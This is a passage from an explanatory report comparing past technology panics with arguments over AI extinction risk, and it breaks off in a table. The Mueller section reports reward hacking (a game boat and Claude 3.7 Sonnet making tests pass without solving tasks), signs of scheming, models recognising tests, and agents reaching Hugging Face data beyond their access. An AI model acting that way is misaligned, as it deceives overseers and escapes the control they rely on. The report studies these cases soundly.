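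Two teams have combined studies that followed young people over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, covered 24 studies with over 17,000 participants and found a small but real link with later aggression. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, covered 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and concluded that there was no link worth worrying about. The teams' estimates of the link differ much less than their conclusions do. Squaring the correlation between game play and later aggression gives a rough idea of how much of the difference in aggression between young people game play could account for.

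| Estimate | Correlation | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier surveys, used by Przybylski and Weinstein as their benchmark | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Prescott and colleagues, with all available controls | 0.078 | 0.6% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all studies | 0.059 | 0.3% |
| Drummond and colleagues, better-designed studies | 0.012 | 0.01% |
| Przybylski and Weinstein, after adjustment | 0.01 | 0.01% |

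Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter, a limit they admit is debatable. One reviewer of their paper wanted a limit of about 0.04, under which their main result would have supported the link, and another wanted 0.2.

Aggressive teenagers may also choose violent games. The Star's *Do violent video games make young people more aggressive?* (2024) reported a study of 3,010 Czech teenagers that found no evidence that the games increased physical aggression. *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026) criticised the study and reanalysed its data. In the new analysis, teenagers who played violent games more were more aggressive than other teenagers. But when a teenager played them more than he or she usually did, this was linked to lower aggression, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the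 games cause aggression.

Participants' beliefs about a study can also distort its results. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers hoped to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that the researchers hoped to confirm that the games have no effect. Regular players appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers hoped to find a link. Studies of this kind may therefore miss a real link as well as find a false one.

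The public feared that video games would lead to shootings and crime. An American Psychological Association task force linked games to aggression but found insufficient evidence of a link to delinquency or crime. Arrests of American minors for violent crime fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and 2019, while games became far more realistic. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. As far as anyone can tell, the warning about serious violence was a false alarm, but games may have a very small effect on everyday aggression.

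### Cyberporn and the 1996 Act

Fear for children led to a federal law on online pornography. Time magazine's cover story of 3 July 1995, "Cyberporn", relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, which a Georgetown law journal had published without peer review. Technology Liberation Front's *technopanics and the great social networking scare* (2008) calls the study bogus and describes its most famous figure, 83.5%, as the share of all online images that were pornographic. But Rimm claimed this only for pictures in certain groups on Usenet, a network of discussion boards.

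Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied online commerce at Vanderbilt University, quickly showed how misleading the figure was. By Rimm's own numbers, the Usenet groups with pornographic pictures accounted for about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet for about 11% of internet traffic. The share of internet messages in such groups was therefore roughly

$$0.03 \times 0.11 \approx 0.0033,$$

or a third of one per cent. Most of the files Rimm had counted were not on the internet at all but on commercial bulletin boards that customers dialled into separately. Time acknowledged serious problems with the study three weeks later. By then Senator Charles Grassley had told the Senate that 83.5% of computerised photographs on the internet were pornographic.

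The Senate had already approved the Communications Decency Act when the Time story appeared, although critics often say that the study led Congress to pass it. Senator James Exon introduced the bill in February 1995, and the Senate approved it by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June. Exon helped persuade senators by showing them a blue folder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet. The study later gave supporters a striking number while the House was still considering the matter.

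President Clinton signed the Act in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the same day.

In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in *Reno v. ACLU*. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the government had a strong interest in protecting children, but objected to its method. The Act did not define its key terms clearly, so people could not know whether discussing birth control or prison rape might be a crime. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so they would have had to remove material that adults had a right to see. Parents could use filtering software instead, which restricted much less speech.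 Stevens wrote that the interest in free expression outweighed "any theoretical but unproven benefit of censorship". The ban on obscene material, which the Constitution does not protect, remained in force, as did Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Rimm greatly exaggerated how much pornography was on the internet in 1995, but the people who expected children to come across it were right. In a 2022 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, 73% of American teenagers said they had seen pornography online. It is unclear how much harm this has done, since researchers can't ethically show pornography to some children and not others. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require pornographic sites to check visitors' ages, which had become much easier since 1997.

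### Predators on MySpace

In *To Catch a Predator?*, Marwick compared the alarm over cyberporn with the later alarm over sexual predators on MySpace, and coined the word "technopanic" for both. Marwick linked media coverage of each directly to bills restricting what people could see online. In July 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 for the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made many schools and libraries block social networks. The Senate never voted on it.

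Cassell and Cramer collected the figures behind the alarm. NBC's programme "To Catch a Predator" quoted a police estimate that 50,000 predators were online at any moment. Kenneth Lanning, a former FBI specialist in crimes against children, later said that people had used the same number in the 1980s for abductions and for murders by satanic cults. He called it a "Goldilocks number", neither too small nor too large.

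Another common claim was that one in five American teenagers had received sexual solicitations online. This came from a proper survey of about 1,500 young people in 2000, but the survey counted any unwanted sexual question or talk as a solicitation, and about half of the solicitations came from other young people.

David Finkelhor, who had worked on that survey, also helped study the crimes themselves. *Online "Predators" and their Victims* (Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2008) described a survey of 2,576 American police agencies about arrests made in 2000 and 2001. The researchers interviewed investigators about 612 cases, of which 129 began with a meeting online. Only 5% of the offenders in those 129 cases had pretended to be teenagers. No victim was younger than 12, and 99% were between 13 and 17. Most victims knew they were talking to an adult who wanted sex, and 73% of those who met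 the offender for sex did so more than once.

These were serious crimes, but they mostly involved adults who seduced teenagers, not strangers who tricked or abducted small children. Police made about 500 such arrests in a year, roughly 7% of the number for statutory rape, which is sex with someone too young to consent. The usual advice to hide personal details and watch out for impostors therefore missed the main problem. The arrests took place before MySpace existed, but *'Predator' myths exposed* (Collier, 2008) quotes the researchers as saying that social networks did not appear to increase the risk.

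The finding that offenders rarely lied about who they were does not hold for a newer crime, financial sextortion, in which criminals often pose as girls, persuade teenage boys to send naked pictures and threaten to publish them unless the boys pay. American investigators counted at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, between October 2021 and March 2023, and linked the crime to at least 20 suicides. The warning about online predators exaggerated the danger at the time and described the wrong crime, but deceptive strangers did later become a serious threat in another form.

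### Social media, the unsettled case

In 2011, 36% of American high-school girls said in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. By 2021 the share was 57%, and in 2023 it was still 53%. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise. They became part of teenage life in the early 2010s, just as mental health began to worsen, and Haidt says they replaced sleep, free play and time with friends. He wants no smartphones before high school and no social media before 16.

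Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in Nature and wrote that the science did not support its central claim. Hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Orben and Przybylski had found in 2019 that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being. Depression may lead teenagers to use social media more. Part of the recorded rise may also come from better screening and changes in how hospitals record cases.

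Haidt replies that studies of individuals miss effects on the whole group. If all of a girl's friends move their social lives onto Instagram, she may be lonelier whether or not she joins them, and comparing her with them will not reveal the harm. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test.

The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin partly avoided the problem with the kind of comparison Gentzkow and Shapiro had used for television. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students before and after it reached a whole campus. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But they studied college students, not children, and early Facebook was very different from TikTok.

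The studies of 2025 and early 2026 have not settled the argument:

- Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid more than 35,000 adult Americans to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Those who stayed away for six weeks felt slightly better than those who stayed away for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.
- Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child used social media more than usual, symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later. Being more depressed than usual did not predict more use.
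- Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years. Heavier use of social media did not predict more anxiety or depression the following year.
- Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English schools and found that pupils' well-being was no better where schools restricted phones. Pupils there used their phones less in school, but not significantly less overall.

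The experiments make a small average harm to adults plausible, but the evidence on children is still contradictory. A small average harm could also hide serious harm to a few people. To get a firmer answer, Orben and colleagues have designed a trial in Bradford, England, that limits social media use for pupils in randomly chosen year groups but not for other pupils.

Two American juries ruled against social media companies before researchers had settled whether the platforms harm children. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded her $6 million in total. Her lawyers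 had blamed design features such as endless scrolling rather than what other users posted. Both companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' conduct was a substantial cause of one woman's suffering, so its verdict can't show how social media affects teenagers in general.

Australia has gone furthest in restricting children's use of social media. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, though one child may have had several. But in March 2026 the online safety regulator reported that most parents whose children had held accounts on the main platforms said their children still had them. This makes the law harder to judge, because if teenagers'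 mental health doesn't improve, supporters can say the limit never really took effect.

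## How do policy scholars use this record against claims of AI extinction?

Sceptics make three arguments against the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Adam Thierer and several other policy analysts argue that fears of technology, such as the panics over comic books and cyberporn, follow a pattern and almost always fade, so this one probably will too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that powerful technologies spread slowly, which gives people time to keep AI under control. Milton Mueller argues that the extinction story misunderstands what machines are. Only the first argument depends on the old panics, so showing that they are a poor guide to AI would not answer the other two.

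### Thierer on appeals to fear

Thierer set out the fullest version of the pattern argument in 2013, ten years before the AI extinction statement. He borrowed a scheme for appeals to fear from Douglas Walton, who studied argumentation:

1. Here is a situation that frightens you.
2. If you do a certain thing, that situation will come about.
3. So you should not do it.

Thierer's example is the claim that violent games make children violent. He objects that the evidence is disputed, that upbringing and mental health also matter, that children react differently to the same game, and that parents have choices short of a ban. He calls this kind of reasoning a logical fallacy, which is too strong. A warning not to touch a wire because it is live has the same form, and it is good advice if the wire is live. Thierer's objections are about whether the premises are true, so a critic has to argue them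 separately for each new warning.

Two of the arguments against fears about violent video games also apply well to AI. The evidence that AI would escape human control is disputed, and governments have choices short of banning its development. But the argument that most children play violent games unharmed has no equivalent, because extinction would kill everyone.

Thierer then gives six reasons why pessimism dominates debates about information technology. Adults exaggerate the danger of whatever is new to the young. People remember the past as better than it was. Bad news attracts readers. Campaigners, companies and officials can gain money or influence from alarm. Intellectuals look down on popular tastes. People also tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect in 1983. Thierer argues that these forces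 reinforce one another, as anxious readers reward alarming stories, politicians respond to those readers, and researchers can get money more easily to study a problem than to show that none exists.

One of Thierer's examples is the merger of the internet company AOL and the media company Time Warner. When the companies announced it in 2000, a columnist wrote of "new totalitarianisms". By January 2003 the merged company had reported losses of $99 billion, and it soon dropped AOL from its name. Thierer complains that hardly anybody went back to ask the critics about their predictions.

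Some of Thierer's six reasons for panics about technology fit the AI warnings. One is that bad news attracts readers. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote an editor at The Guardian who said that its article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Nostalgia and snobbery fit less well, since many of those giving the warnings are engineers who build the technology. A taste for bad news also helps true warnings spread as well as false ones. Thierer worries that repeated false alarms will lead people to ignore a real danger, but treating every alarm as a panic would have the same effect.

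Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs that a piece of writing belongs to the AI technopanic, including religious language about godlike machines, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of what those controls would cost. Most of these signs concern style. The one-sentence statement of 2023 still makes the extinction claim, though it shows only the last sign.

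Policy scholars have a better point when they use this record to question extreme remedies. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would probably end before the century did unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. Nobody created that government, and humanity survived. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that nations have managed nuclear weapons voluntarily and mostly peacefully, and that AI, which is not a weapon, should be easier to manage. Russell's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust claims that only an extreme remedy will work. But the management wasn't all voluntary, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 binds its members and inspectors check on them. Luck may also have helped humanity survive.

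### The tech panic cycle

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) used the pattern to make a forecast. They applied the privacy panic cycle, which Castro had helped devise, to technology in general, and named its four stages Trusting Beginnings, Rising Panic, Deflating Fears and Moving On.

In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and music, in the second stage. They advised governments not to pass laws aimed at it until the fourth stage, when people ridicule the old fears and campaigners turn to newer concerns. Their evidence comes from three older technologies.

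| Technology | What people feared | How the fear ended, according to Grady and Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Printed books | Cheap novels would drive the young to crime, madness and suicide | More people learned to read, and authorities stopped blaming novels |
| Recorded sound | Records would ruin musicians, and jazz would corrupt listeners | The public embraced records, and the American musicians' union made a deal over royalties |
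| Film | Cinemas would teach crime | Officials came to see social conditions as the cause; in 1932 Britain's home secretary thought films prevented more crime than they caused |

Newspapers printed absurd claims. One blamed sentimental novels for the suicide of a 16-year-old girl whose father had forbidden her to see young men, and in 1927 a German doctor blamed the jazz age for tooth decay.

The musicians' fears were more reasonable. Their union says that about 22,000 musicians who made a living accompanying silent films lost their jobs when films gained sound. In 1942 the union banned its members from making records, and it ended the ban only in return for royalties. Grady and Castro call the musicians' fears clearly unfounded because live music survived. But the fears faded partly because the film musicians had already lost their jobs and the union had won royalties on records.

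Grady and Castro also write that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the older technologies, but they describe officials in Denmark, France and Britain censoring or banning films. They concede that some of the early fears had a basis, and that "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". That concession weakens their case, because a harm that people avoided by adapting gives no reason to relax about the next one.

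The cycle seems hard to disprove because its definition rules out disaster. Its last stage includes the statement that "the tech apocalypse never arrives", so if a feared harm did arrive, the episode would no longer count as a panic and would be removed from the list.

Such a list leaves out cases like leaded petrol, where public opinion went through all the stages of the cycle but the harm was real. In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery. Newspapers called the fuel "loony gas", several cities and states banned it, and some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a government committee found no reason for a ban. The fear faded, and drivers bought the fuel for decades. But the doctors were right. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from car exhaust had lowered Americans' IQ by a total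 of 824 million points.

The cycle also doesn't specify how long each stage lasts. In Grady and Castro's account, the fear of printed books began with a fifteenth-century abbot and lasted until the early twentieth century, while the fear of recorded sound lasted from 1878 to the 1940s. Pew's figures show that Americans' concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, although far more people now use it. That seems to count against the forecast, but a defender can always say that the third stage hasn't started yet.

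Fears that fade sometimes return. Grady and Castro cite Bill Joy's 2000 essay as an alarm that people had moved on from by 2008, when Wired ran a calmer article. By 2023, the fear of intelligent machines was back and much stronger. Thierer is more careful on this point than his successors. He offers several guesses about why panics pass, including that people adjust, and says the question needs more study.

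Grady and Castro chose their three technologies because each, like generative AI, has many uses, offers new kinds of content and makes content cheaper. The extinction warning concerns a different trait, the ability to make plans and carry them out, which novels and records lack. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues admit that the reaction to AI is unprecedented, and note that for all the criticism of Facebook, nobody accused Mark Zuckerberg of wiping out humanity. This admission is hard to reconcile with Grady and Castro's lesson for policymakers, "This Time Is Not Different".

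James Lewis makes the pattern argument most bluntly. In his CSIS commentary, he recalls a magazine announcing in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and points out that it has entered an age of obesity instead. He leaves out the work people did to prevent famine. Plant breeders developed more productive wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

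Most of the commentary explains why people believe in an AI catastrophe. Lewis blames the memory of nuclear terror, the films it inspired, a loss of faith in democratic governments after failures such as the 2008 financial crisis, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. These explanations are plausible, but he treats the main issue, whether the fears are right, as settled from the start. He writes that the question is "not whether they are right, since they are not".

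### Do warnings from the builders count for more?

The warnings about AI come partly from the people who make it, unlike the campaign against comics, which was led by a psychiatrist who did not publish them. Some observers think this makes the AI warnings more credible, because the builders know the technology best and might be expected to play down its dangers. Others think the warnings are a sales technique.

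Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe two motives for warning of AI extinction. Companies engage in "AI Panic Marketing", which makes their products seem powerful by suggesting they could end the world. Campaign groups run "Panic-as-a-Business", publicising a catastrophe and raising money to fight it.

Critics of the technology industry make a similar charge. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) call the alarm an inverted moral panic. In the moral panics Stanley Cohen described, editors, bishops and politicians condemn a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that with AI, chief executives and investors warn about their own products while asking for more capital and energy to build them. Strict licensing could also shut out smaller competitors, and talk of extinction distracts from pollution, surveillance and the use of other people's work.

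The companies' conduct somewhat supports this view. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and a year later it opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. OpenAI warned of the danger more strongly than it supported regulation, though it may have had honest objections to the bill.

Marketing can't explain all the warnings, though. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI and had an AI product to sell, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The company later said it would let former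 employees keep their shares.

People who give up jobs or money to issue a warning are probably sincere, but they may still be wrong. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Mueller likewise says in the Georgia Tech release that computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political effects. On this evidence, insiders deserve more trust about what AI will be able to do than about how people will respond to it, and the extinction claim depends on both.

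Luccioni and LaCroix cite a headline about Anthropic warning of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about everything that might go wrong, so this kind of warning from insiders is weak evidence, whether it is read as marketing or as an admission of danger.

Signatures on open letters can also mislead readers about what the signers believe. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe interviews that Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec held with early signers of a March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Most of those interviewed did not expect an apocalypse, and one "disagreed with almost every line". But that letter raised several concerns, whereas the May 2023 statement was a single sentence about extinction, so its signers are unlikely to have missed the subject.

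Both sides have interests to declare.

| Who | Position on AI extinction | Employer or funding |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Calls the fear a technopanic | At the Mercatus Center in 2013 and the R Street Institute by 2024; both favour light regulation, and Google has supported both |
| Grady and Castro | Call it a tech panic | The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that technology companies partly fund |
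| Lewis | Calls it nonsense | CSIS, which takes money from governments and from defence and technology companies |
| Center for AI Safety | Published the 2023 extinction statement | Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was its main funder in 2022 |
| Future of Life Institute | Published the pause letter | Elon Musk was its main funder until 2021; Vitalik Buterin then gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million |
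| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Considers extinction the default outcome | Nearly $15 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020 |

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe in detail who funds the warnings, but not who funds the institutes where Thierer and his co-author Taylor Barkley work. Some money from those giving the warnings has also gone into AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early $124 million investment in Anthropic. Luccioni also has a connection to the industry, having worked for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

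None of this shows who is right. The consultants who warned about the Year 2000 problem made money repairing it, and some exaggerated, but the payroll software had real faults.

### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal. They don't think AI is trivial or call the fear of it a panic, but they reject treating it as "a separate species", a phrase the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes.

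They argue that a technology changes the world in four stages. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that writes computer code.
3. People learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps of their own.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them.

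Every stage has its own delays, and better models remove only some of them. American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. The guide gives the current example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

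Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and harms come when people use it, not when researchers develop it, so companies and governments have many chances to step in. They think this would hold even if AI began improving its own design, because most of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They also think people can control a system without first giving it the right goals. A company can limit what the system can access, monitor what it does, keep a way to shut it down, and give it important work only after it has done well at less important work. The guide says this doesn't seem particularly hard.

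Amar Bhidé, who studies innovation, drew on similar history a year earlier in *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024). He argued that AI resembles telephones and vaccines more than nuclear weapons. In his view, technologies from the steam engine to the mRNA vaccine developed gradually, through the efforts of many people working without central direction.

But the vaccine example also shows that a technology that has developed slowly can spread very fast when governments want it badly enough. Scientists spent three decades on mRNA, but in 2020 companies needed less than a year to get from the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorised injections. People who fear a race between the United States and China expect something similar with AI.

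The record of how fast people adopt technologies is better historical evidence than the panics, which show how frightened people were. Its weakness is that software may spread faster than electric motors did. Grady and Castro note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a product is not the same as depending on it. Their essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. That was a fair reply at the time, but use at work has grown a great deal since, so those figures can't settle the matter now.

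Their argument about control also assumes that companies will be careful. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others, which proposes that developers measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that usually succeeds but sometimes fails unpredictably is poorly suited to important work, so cautious firms will wait, but others may not. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to millions of computers at once in 2024, although releasing updates in stages was already a common precaution.

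An incident in July 2026 complicates the distinction between developing AI and using it. Luccioni and LaCroix describe what they call a hacking incident, in which AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets held by Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company that lets agents run on its own network is already using them. But a laboratory's internal use is much harder for outsiders to see than a product launch, so the public would have fewer chances to step in than their essay suggests.

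The best-known reply to the essay came from the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. That scenario, which Kokotajlo also helped write, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within a few years. Alexander thinks the main question is whether AI can improve itself, and he sees no reason to believe that evolution on the African savanna brought human abilities close to the highest possible level. The guide answers that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because people use tools, including AI. It also says that Alexander mostly fails to address the essay's arguments.

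Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

- On forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI but that their lead was shrinking. It projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026.
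- On persuasion, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz in 2025 in which people earned money for correct answers. An AI system was better at talking them into wrong ones than human persuaders, who were also paid for success. Those persuaders had no special training, so the result counts against the prediction without refuting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model should not count as evidence for their view, nor a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent with their claim, which is about AI's effects on society, but it leaves few results that could quickly change a reader's mind. They also have a stake in the idea, since they are turning the essay into a book for publication in 2027.

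In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens (2026) suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Thierer makes the same kind of argument against the other side, and neither argument proves much. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more substantial objection. The essay allows for machines that can think much as people do, and the post questions whether such a technology can be called normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the word describes how people should treat AI, and that they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if it had made the contrast clear.

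Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also narrower than many of their admirers suppose. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that it does not extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes. It also does not cover the distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and say of what comes after it, "We do not know". They give a reason to doubt that extinction is near, but don't claim to have shown that it could never happen.

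### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller's December 2025 paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy rests its case on what words like "intelligence" and "goal" can mean when people apply them to machines. That case would be no stronger or weaker if every earlier warning about computers had come true. He mentions his four decades without a harbinger of doom to explain why the AI warnings caught his attention. He thinks the fear of extinction combines three mistakes.

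Mueller calls the first of them generality. People who warn about AGI assume that a machine could have all-purpose intelligence, but they disagree on what that is. Some mean intelligence that matches a human's, and others mean something far beyond it. He sees only machines that are good at particular tasks.

He is right that the term is vague, and Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar complaint about the term "AI". But the extinction warning does not depend on the term, because a machine much better than people at a few things, such as planning, hacking and persuasion, would be dangerous whatever it was called. The release adds that fast calculation does not make AI creative or capable of complex problem-solving. That claim was out of date by late 2026, because AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

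Anthropomorphism is the mistake of attributing human motives to machines. Mueller argues that an AI system pursues whatever goal people have trained or told it to pursue, and that when it misbehaves, the fault lies in the instructions. In his example, an AI playing a boat-racing game scored more points by going in circles than it could by finishing the race. He compares the AI to a company that obeys the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose, and says that programmers can correct the machine.

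People who fear AI use the same boat as an example. OpenAI publicised it in 2016 to show how easily designers can reward the wrong thing, which was Norbert Wiener's worry in 1960. The boat didn't do what its makers wanted, even though it had no will of its own. Mueller and his opponents agree about what happened but disagree about whether people will always be able to correct such failures. In a simple game, anyone can see the boat going in circles. Correcting a modern AI system usually means retraining and testing it, since there is no single line of code to change. Developers have also found that some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

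Mueller supported his view by claiming that neither scheming nor reward hacking had appeared in deployed systems. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while pretending to cooperate. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, as the boat did.

The claim about reward hacking was already wrong when the paper came out. In February 2025 Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it was releasing to the public, sometimes made a program pass its tests without solving the underlying problem. The claim about scheming was closer to the truth. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported signs of scheming in tests of models from several developers, including some already on sale. But they had no evidence that models in ordinary use were about to start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

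Another of Mueller's premises, that AI does not act autonomously, has quickly become dated. The release gives the example of a person typing a prompt into ChatGPT. Agents now work for hours on a single instruction and choose many of the steps themselves. Mueller can still say that the goal comes from outside, because a person sets the task, but it is harder to say that a person is directing what the agent does next.

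People who fear losing control of AI can point out that, in the Hugging Face incident, agents went where they were not supposed to go. Luccioni and LaCroix see a security failure at OpenAI, and object that calling the agents "rogue" shifts blame from the company to its software. The two readings are compatible, because a company can be at fault for failing to contain software that behaves in ways it did not intend.

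Mueller uses "omnipotence" to mean the assumption that enough intelligence brings unlimited power. An AI would need robots and its own power supply to do without people, and the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

Mueller's strongest argument is that an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how the machines would keep running, or why shutting down would not matter to them. The usual reply is that people would build the necessary robots and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons, and that a capable system would wait until they had. This reply depends on the system wanting to survive, which Mueller denies. But a system pursuing a badly chosen goal, or following the orders of someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, could do terrible damage without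 planning for its own future.

The argument from physics is weaker, because physical limits rule out an all-powerful machine but still allow one much more capable than a person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre draws millions of times as much.

Mueller concludes from these three arguments that governments should stop looking for a single law to control AI, because the term covers many applications that each already have their own rules and experts. For example, copyright law can deal with the copying of books and pictures to train models, and the Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine. Someone who rejects his view of extinction could still accept this conclusion, because a drug regulator knows more about medical risks than a general AI agency would. Regulating by sector works less well for a general-purpose agent that both writes software and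 handles payments, or for one that escapes from its developer's network before it is used in any sector.

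## Is it better to regulate early or to wait?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone settles whether it could cause human extinction. Grady and Castro would delay new laws until public fears have faded, and Mueller would leave AI to the agencies that already oversee each industry. Many people who fear extinction want strict rules before companies build more capable systems. Both camps cite the history of older technologies, where early action sometimes worked well and sometimes did lasting damage.

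### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that both regulating early and waiting have drawbacks. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI seems to fit this description. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had released it widely.

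*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For example, a country can close a power station that turns out to be dangerous if it has many small ones, but not if it relies on a few huge ones, though these may supply cheaper electricity. He also warned against relying on a few experts, giving the example of Robert Kehoe, whose mistaken view of how much lead was safe dominated the field for decades.

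*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviewed the forty years after Collingridge's first examples and found the dilemma real but less severe than it sounds. A new technology often does harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits gases that chemists already understand. Governments have usually cleaned up such pollution late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and this worked because the damage was mostly reversible.

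Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success despite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Engineers could not predict every accident, so they built in several layers of protection. Regulators had few plants to watch, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Parson places AI in a harder group, with nanotechnology and cloning. Like Mueller, he objects that the term "AI" covers many different activities, so a law aimed at AI may cover too much or too little.

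### From bans to adaptation

Thierer ranks the possible responses to a risky technology from most to least restrictive. The AI examples below were added for this report.

| Response | What it involves | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
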